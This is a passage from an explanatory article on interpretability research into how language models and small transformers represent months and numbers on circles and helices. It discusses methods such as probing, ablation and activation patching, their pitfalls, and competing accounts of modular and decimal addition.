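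The bending may help too. Modell and colleagues point out that much of what one layer passes to the next goes through dot products, and that dot products can read more functions of a concept from a curve that bends through more dimensions. On a flat circle, a probe aimed at January gives 1 for January, 0.87 for February and 0.5 for March. If the probe also uses the second wave, with equal weight, it gives 1, 0.68 and 0, so it picks out January much more sharply. On the flat circle, a dot product can't read a quantity that peaks twice a year.

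Fu and colleagues found some evidence that a useful arrangement helps a model learn a task. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one. Both models developed the waves, but a probe could read the last digit only in the first, which then learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster. Replacing the numbers also removed everything else a model could learn about them from text, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference. In another experiment, transformers trained only on nine-digit addition developed the same waves, and probes read the last digit almost perfectly, so the task itself must have produced the arrangement in those models.

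Like Goodfire, Karkada and colleagues think language models compute with these shapes, and they cite work on modular addition and on deciding where to break a line of text. Their theory can't confirm or refute this, because it predicts the same circle whether or not any later layer uses it.

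## How to show that a network uses a structure found in it

Only experiments on the network itself can show whether its later layers use a shape such as the circle of months. Researchers can read a property from the activations with a probe, remove it, replace it with another value, or trace the weights that process it, and the evidence gets stronger in that order. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Removing it can show that the task depends on it, and replacing it can show that later layers treat it as, say, the month. Only tracing the weights shows how the network processes it next.

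Philosophers of mind set similar conditions for a part of a system to count as representing a property. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require the part to carry information about the property, which is all a probe tests for. They also require the system to use that information for the task, and the part to be able to misrepresent the property.

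### A network small enough to check

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how such experiments can mislead. Adding a fourth unit lets the network do calendar arithmetic. The network takes the number of a month and an offset as inputs, and outputs a weighted sum of its hidden units.

| Hidden unit | "Two months after April" | "Six months after October" | Weight in the output |
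|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy of the month | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Silent unit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Working copy of the month | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Offset | 2 | 6 | 1 |

For "two months after April," the output is 4 + 2 = 6, which stands for June. A probe can read the month perfectly from either copy.

Ablation means removing part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and watching the output. Setting the working copy to zero changes the answer from 6 to 2, while doing the same to the spare copy leaves it at 6.

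Patching replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another input. We can run the network on the October question, save the working copy's value of 10, and insert it into a run on the April question. The output becomes 10 + 2 = 12, or December. The algorithm "take the month and add the offset" predicts this, since the month is now October and the offset is still two. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches, over many pairs of inputs, that produce the output the algorithm predicts. For pairs with different months, IIA is 100% for the working copy and 0% for the spare one.

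A language model rarely keeps the month in a single neuron, so researchers patch a direction or a subspace instead. If h is the activation on the April question, h′ is the activation on the October question and v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

This sets the component of h along v to the October value and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged. For a subspace, researchers do the same along several perpendicular directions at once.

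Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and a number of directions. The search then patches between many pairs of inputs, compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues allowed up to eight directions for the months in Llama. Because DAS trains the directions to produce the predicted outputs, it can find ones that do so through a mechanism the network never uses without patching.

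### Information that nothing uses

A probe can find a structure that the network doesn't use, and the simplest example is a spare copy. Something similar happens in Llama. Probes find the circle of months at the month's own position, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle at the layer and position where the model combines the month with the offset.

A powerful probe can also learn the property instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the field never settled on a solution. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing attributes this kind of difficulty to the lack of an agreed theory of how networks encode information, which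 leaves no principled way to choose a probe.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Using its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could still tell positive from negative better than chance. The activations of a random network still carry information about the words in a sentence, and the probe can learn which words go with which sentiment. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find apparently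 interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and check whether the trained network does better. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Twenty random networks can be enough, since the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, if the trained network beats them all. Other baselines are useful for narrower questions. For example, randomising only some of the layers can show whether a circle of months was already present in the embeddings.

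Researchers can also overlook a feature that the network does use. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple features dominate the variance of activations even when complex features matter equally to the output. Suppose one feature varies ten times as widely as another, and the next layer gives the smaller one ten times the weight. Both then affect the output equally, but the larger one accounts for about 99% of the variance. PCA would put it first, and a plot might leave out the other. So a circle that stands out in a PCA plot isn't necessarily what the network relies on most.

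### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation tests whether a part of the activation is necessary for the task, while patching tests whether changing that part is sufficient to change the answer in the predicted way. A part can pass one test and fail the other.

Removing a part of a network may not change its output, even if the network normally uses that part. If the calendar network had a second copy of the part that switched on only when the first was missing, the network would still answer June after the first was ablated. Language models have backups of this kind, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats them as cases of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

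Removing a subspace can also hurt performance regardless of what the subspace represents, because setting it to zero may produce an activation unlike any the later layers ever receive. Patching tests a more specific prediction. If the answer changes to December, and not just to something other than June, we have much better reason to think that the patched part represented the month.

### Waking a dormant path

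Patching can go wrong too. For example, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) is the direction halfway between the spare copy and the silent unit. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the spare copy has a weight of zero and the silent unit is 0 for both questions. But the two questions differ by 0.71 × (10 − 4) = 4.24 along v, so patching along v adds 4.24v, which raises both units by 3. The activation becomes (7, 3, 4, 2), and the output is 2 × 3 + 4 + 2 = 12.

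The result is December again, and the patch works equally well for every other pair of questions. The spare copy supplies the information and the silent unit passes it on, even though it is always zero when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant path. Nothing in DAS favors the working copy, since this direction and infinitely many others also have an IIA of 100%.

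They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had earlier traced how certain attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second and pass this on to later heads, which copy the other name. The MLP layers in between seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes the repeated name's position in the neurons of one of these MLPs, and for another in the residual stream just after it.

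The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 124% |
| The direction that DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

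The disconnected part is the part that cannot affect the output. A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 neurons to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. No part of the residual stream is fully disconnected in this way, so the part removed there was the one that the three main name-copying heads do not use.

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP had a larger effect than patching the whole layer, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can have no effect by itself. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original direction. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part of the direction hardly changed the effect. They consider the stream a safer place to patch because everything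 that earlier layers write at that position must pass through it.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer to the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argue that a single component seldom changes the answer alone, but that three components with effects of this size would.

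Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions. In the original three-unit network, the working copy also has a disconnected part, because the silent unit could cancel some of its effect. When they removed that part, a patch that should have changed the output from 1 to 5 changed it only to 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction that both sides regard as genuine. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally rescales the vector to length one, which restores the full effect for both the working copy and the dormant path. Either way, the test can't pick out the working copy in a network this small.

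The toy network has no nonlinear step, so we can rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer and rewrite the weights to match. A suitable rotation turns the dormant-path direction into the working copy and produces a new spare copy and a new silent unit. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rewriting would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

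Makelov and colleagues also found that patching one direction in a larger GPT-2 could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues answer that such a direction is evidence only for the algorithm "give the other prompt's answer" and would probably fail on any other pair. They want researchers to train each direction on many examples and test it on different ones.

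The two groups agree on most of the data. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, the position of the name had an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Whatever one calls the MLP result, it is poor evidence that GPT-2 keeps the position there. Patching the whole layer would have been enough to raise that doubt.

### Joining two unrelated directions

In a dormant path, one of the two directions does nothing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a search can also combine two directions that both have real but unrelated functions. They looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a way of patching that seemed to confirm that the model used this rule, because inserting the value from a sentence about a woman made plural verbs more likely. But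 one direction distinguished men from women, another controlled the verb, and the search had combined them.

Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, so it reads a value and writes the new one along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more general linear map within a plane, which can read along one direction and write along another. Rotations alone didn't give consistent results on either of their two main tasks. That is a good reason to prefer rotations, although the paper proves that they can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

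Sutter and colleagues also tested addition in Llama-3.1-8B. People carry a one from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. If Llama stores the carry somewhere, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such patches worked with the more general map. But when the researchers removed the whole plane that this map had found, Llama still answered 98.8% of sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. So the plane was sufficient to control the tens digit but apparently not necessary for addition, though the researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated.

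A second check, which doesn't depend on removal, was to move activations to every part of the plane and record what the model did at each point. For a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural, the activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, the natural activations differed along one diagonal of the plane while the output changed along the other, so the natural difference between carrying and not carrying had no effect on the output within that plane.

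### Maps that can match any algorithm

Curved representations seem to need more flexible maps than these, because a circle or a helix may not line up with any single direction. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a map with no restrictions can match almost any network to any algorithm.

A lookup table illustrates the idea. If every question has its own activation, the table can give each activation two labels, a month and "everything else". Swapping the months of two questions gives a new pair of labels, and the table can match this pair to any activation that makes the network output the right answer. Every patch then succeeds by construction, even if nothing in the network resembles a month. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that the inputs could be numbered in a list. It also requires that different inputs have different activations at every layer,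 that each layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

In practice, the last two assumptions weren't the main obstacle. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights, using sentences with two names like those above, and reached an IIA of 100%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of linear maps stayed closer to the model's own. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Their dilemma is that linear maps may miss what the network does, but the test is meaningless without a limit on how complex the maps can be.

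Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the system does with inputs not used to build the map.

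Their example is a child who can tell whether two faces have the same expression, whether two shapes match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned a general method, we expect it to work for arrows that point up or down as well. A table built from faces and shapes predicts nothing about arrows. The nonlinear maps fail in the same way, with low IIA when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training. Linear maps have done better. In 2025, Jing Huang and others found that variables located with linear maps help predict how models handle altered tasks, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

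Testing on new inputs is a good reply to the theorem, but it doesn't catch every false result. The false link between gender and verbs also worked on sentences the search hadn't seen. Two incompatible algorithms can also both have a high IIA, so it helps to test rival algorithms as well.

### How hard the researcher pushes

We could make the calendar network output any month by setting its silent unit to a suitable value. This proves that the unit can affect the output, but it does not show how the network gets its answers, because the unit is zero for every real question.

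A push along a direction the network does use can also mislead if it is much larger than any natural difference. It may overwhelm the rest of the computation or send later layers into a range where they behave differently. Feucht and colleagues scaled up the circles tenfold when they steered Llama's sums, and the function vectors that Shih and colleagues studied were also far longer than natural differences. An effect is much stronger evidence if it persists when the researcher shrinks the push to natural size.

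Patched values come from real inputs, so they have a natural size along the patched direction, but patching can still create combinations that never occur. Even the legitimate patch on the working copy produces the activation (4, 0, 10, 2), in which the two copies of the month disagree. An unusual activation is therefore a reason for further checks, not a refutation.

### Tracing the components

Even if a patch passes all these tests, the later layers could still be using a table, a dial or ordinary addition. To find out which, researchers have to identify the heads and neurons that write, read and transform the value.

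Makelov and colleagues did part of this for the position of the name. They used the weights of the three name-copying heads to calculate which direction in the residual stream most shifts the heads' attention from one name to the other. DAS had independently found a direction whose cosine with this one was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical random direction. They also showed that the heads already known to detect the repeated name write along the DAS direction, so it connects those heads to the ones that copy the name.

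A further test, freezing, checks whether a patch's effect passes through particular neurons. The researcher patches a value but holds certain later neurons at the values they had without the patch. If those neurons normally carry the effect, it should shrink. Hindupur and colleagues traced one of the numbers in Qwen's comparisons to a single attention head that copies it. When they froze 12 neurons in the next steps, patching the numbers had much less effect.

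Such lists of components can be incomplete. Wang and others had singled out two heads in one layer of GPT-2 as the source of the name's position. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the outputs of those two heads together, the IIA was below 20%. It approached the IIA for the whole layer only when they included nearly all the other heads.

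## Modular addition in small networks

The clearest known case of a network operating on a circle is a small transformer that only does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The number of hours on the clock is called the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that adds with a modulus of 113.

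The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Memorisation can't explain the accuracy on unseen questions, because the network was never trained on their answers.

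### Adding angles

The trained embeddings put the 113 numbers on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next moves k/113 of the way around, so the numbers go around k times. The embeddings contained six frequencies, and later parts of the network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A twelve-hour clock with a frequency of 1 is easier to follow. On it, 8 + 6 is the same turn as six months after August: 240° + 180° = 420°, which is 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network that has only the coordinates, (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6, can get there with the school formula for the cosine and its partner for the sine:

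cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The final weights then score each possible answer c by taking the dot product of (0.5, 0.87) and the point for c. This dot product equals cos(a + b − c), so the score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this margin by adding the scores from all its circles. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, its two neighbors score −1.97 each, and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from the right one, scores 2.59.

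Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those directions. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

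The ablations are even more convincing. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rose sharply. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. So the network depends on these directions and gets almost no benefit from the others.

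They also followed the circles through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the circular method while still holding the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new questions stayed low. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Attention can multiply, since it scales values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock. In some of them, they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. These networks also learned to add perfectly, and their embeddings also formed circles. But instead of the multiplying method, which the paper calls Clock, they used one it calls Pizza because it works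 inside the circle rather than along its rim.

Pizza starts by averaging the two points. For 8 and 6 the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which is 0.87 from the centre at 210°, halfway between 180° and 240°. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, so the answer is 2. Other pairs that add up to 2 have averages on the same line through the centre, at either 30° or 210°, and doubling sends both angles to 60°.

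Doubling an angle may look as hard as multiplying, but absolute values are nearly enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ordinary neurons can produce an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative. If the average is (x, y), a simple version of the method computes

first coordinate = |x| − |y| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (1.18 − 0.32) / 1.41 = 0.61

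This point is at 63°, closer to 2 o'clock than to any other hour.

Trained networks use many more neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that also add their two inputs together, and found that each neuron's output angle is twice its input angle. A neuron that responds most to averages near 210° therefore adds most to the score of the number at 60°, since 420° is the same angle as 60°. Each neuron alone indicates the answer poorly, but the neurons' preferred angles are evenly spread around the circle, so their errors largely cancel. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the same step as numerical integration, in which a sum over many points approximates an integral.

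Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks, because the average's distance from the centre, |cos((a − b)/2)|, shrinks as the two inputs move apart. All four sums below come to 2.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.5 | 60° |
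| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 | none |

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 4 is 2 and 1 + 7 is 8. The points in each pair are exactly opposite, so both pairs average to the centre of the circle, and Pizza can't produce different answers for them. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some come close. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another.

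This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embeddings, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network got 100%. With one circle left in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Pizza network's embeddings also contained three other circles that did little for the final answer and gave an accuracy of only 16.7% on their own.

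A plot of the embeddings shows circles in both networks, and patching one input should change the answer in the same way in both. The fourth premise, that later layers perform the operation expected from the shape, therefore needs separate evidence. In this case, that evidence came from the pattern of errors and the arithmetic inside the neurons.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the normal attention the networks kept. Networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Some of the rest had numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

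### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that Clock and Pizza are really different, arguing that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem describes how to recover a number from its remainders. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1, each hour on a twelve-hour clock has its own pair of remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. The sum 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same.

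Circles can do the same thing. At a frequency of 4, each hour is a turn of 120°, so the twelve hours fall on three points, one for each remainder when divided by 3. At a frequency of 3, they fall on four points, one for each remainder when divided by 4. The two cosine scores add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

But 113 is prime, so no circle can group the numbers exactly by remainder. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact groups with approximate ones, each containing numbers that lie close together on a circle. At a frequency of 14, a step of 8 turns the circle by 112/113 of a full turn, which puts 0, 8, 16 and 24 next to one another, about 3° apart. A number's position on that circle therefore roughly indicates its remainder when divided by 8. Each of the other frequencies groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer is in a favoured group on every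 circle. The grouping also helps explain why the best wrong answer in the calculation above was 16 away from the right one, or two steps of 8.

The theory predicts how many circles a network needs, one for each frequency. McCracken and colleagues' formula shows that four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, meaning that at least half the time the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks of both kinds did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

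McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. They grant that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute their features in very different ways. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

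Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the input to the neurons that share a frequency, just after attention. The points for all pairs of numbers would form a circle if attention had already multiplied the coordinates, as in Zhong and colleagues' description of Clock, but would fill a disc if it had only added the embeddings. They found the disc in both kinds of network, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance. The points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, only when they joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them. A torus keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a flattened torus, so they regard all these networks as taking different routes from a torus to the circle of answers.

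This casts some doubt on the claim that attention does the multiplying. It casts less doubt on the account of Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the products to attention and the neurons together. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter paper by the group that reported the disc result, places Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both architectures and Clock-like products in later layers and the final scores.

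The two kinds of network still aren't identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them on two measures that Zhong and colleagues had devised to separate Clock from Pizza. They label the difference on one measure very strong, although the two groups overlap and neither measure classifies every network correctly. Nanda and colleagues' scores also fit the Clock formula better than a pure Pizza's could. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculated that the formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, whereas Nanda and colleagues reported 95% for theirs. A mixture of the two methods could account for the higher figure.

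Sager and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as distinct and found no Pizza in any of their networks. This doesn't settle whether the two are distinct, because their networks receive the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues expect that design to produce a torus and little of Pizza's weakness.

The answer is important for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar solutions. Clock and Pizza had been a prominent counterexample. A shared algorithm would let researchers apply what they learn from one network to the next, but if small changes in design produce unrelated algorithms, they may have to analyze every network from scratch.

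Whether a network gets each angle by multiplying or by averaging matters less for whether it computes with its circles, since it does either way. The remainder theorem describes how several circles together single out an answer, but not how the network gets each angle. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which method it uses, because averaging fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other on a circle.

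### From one task to a language model

These networks are unusually good test cases because researchers can test them on every possible question. Their circles also can't have come from the statistics of text, as the circle of months can, because the networks aren't trained on text. The numbers start as unrelated tokens, and the network learns to arrange them only from the addition task.

The details of one small network may not carry over even to another. When Sager and colleagues changed only how strongly training updated each neuron, the number of neurons effectively in use in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, though the networks still used the same periodic method. A language model differs far more, since it has many layers and must handle addition alongside everything else people write about. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual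 work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

Researchers can also miss a circle if they put the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, a task that earlier work had found much less tidy than addition. The circles appeared once the numbers were ordered as successive powers of a single number. With a modulus of 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding their positions in this list, which the network can do on a circle.

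The small networks are proof that ordinary training can produce arithmetic on circles, and they give researchers an idea of what to look for elsewhere, but we can't tell from them which circles a language model uses. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which draws on Feucht and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with the same circles it uses to add ordinary decimal numbers. These circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not the period of 12 that one would expect for months.

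## How Llama adds numbers, months and weekdays

Some language models that represent months and weekdays on circles can also answer questions about them, so researchers can test whether the models use the circles to do so. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about weekdays. Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31 correctly. GPT-2 also has both circles but answered only 10 and 8 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

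### Moving a month along its circle

To test whether Llama and Mistral depend on the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the activations at the month's position in the prompt form a circle. They moved the activation to another month's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, which removed any other trace of the original month from that activation. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It lost its effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the month or weekday to the end of the prompt.

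Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but their edits can't prove that. They changed the activation at "January" before the model had combined it with "four", so the result shows that two coordinates are enough to pass the month to later layers, but not whether those layers use the circle to do the addition.

In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that its weekdays are more like seven separate states. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday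 at around", moving the Wednesday activation halfway to Thursday barely changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction in which late and early times naturally differ, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

These results don't rule out that the model adds weekdays by rotating around a circle, because rotating between seven fixed positions would be enough to add whole days. But they make it less natural to think that the model can rotate the weekday circle by any amount.

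### Numbers on a helix

The model could instead treat August as 8 and add ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations with a curve that combines a straight line with four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(360°a/2), sin(360°a/2), …, cos(360°a/100), sin(360°a/100)]

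The list in brackets has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these into a point in activation space. On the circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The circle of period 2 has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. A line combined with one circle makes a corkscrew, which is why the whole curve is called a helix.

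They tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing its activation for the first number in a sum with the point on the fitted helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.21. Substituting the whole real activation for the different number raised it by 8.34, and substituting only the first nine principal components of that activation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. For some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the activations probably contain other structure.

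At the end of the prompt, the activations resembled the helix for the sum a + b. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and those in later layers use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark took this as evidence that all three models use the Clock method known from small modular-addition networks. But they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that Clock needs. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

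A circle of period 100 could in principle represent every number up to 99, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on addition and read its provisional answer at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. The model got around the problem by using waves with long periods for the answer's approximate size and waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 for the exact number.

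When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from scratch, it developed no such waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy on the test questions when they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text. The useful waves therefore came from training on text rather than on addition. Fu and colleagues later studied which features of the text make the waves usable. When each training passage contained at most two numbers, the waves in the embeddings were as strong as before, but a linear probe was much worse at recovering a number's remainder after division by 5 or 10.

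### Arithmetic as a bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a very different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, although they also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They focused on Llama 3 8B and found that in its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for most of its arithmetic. They then looked at which sums activate each neuron.

One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the right answer, 158, and its neighbours. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the answer leaves a particular remainder after division by some number, or when the two numbers are the same. Rules like these described 91% of the most important neurons. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one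 rule, accuracy on the sums the rule applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

On this account, the model adds by combining many weak rules rather than following a single procedure. Each rule favours some of the possible answers, and the right answer gets the most total support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and think Fourier features describe only part of it.

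### Where the month meets the offset

Feucht and colleagues connected the calendar questions to this research on addition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to add offsets of up to two full cycles to months, weekdays and hours, and to add two numbers from 1 to 100.

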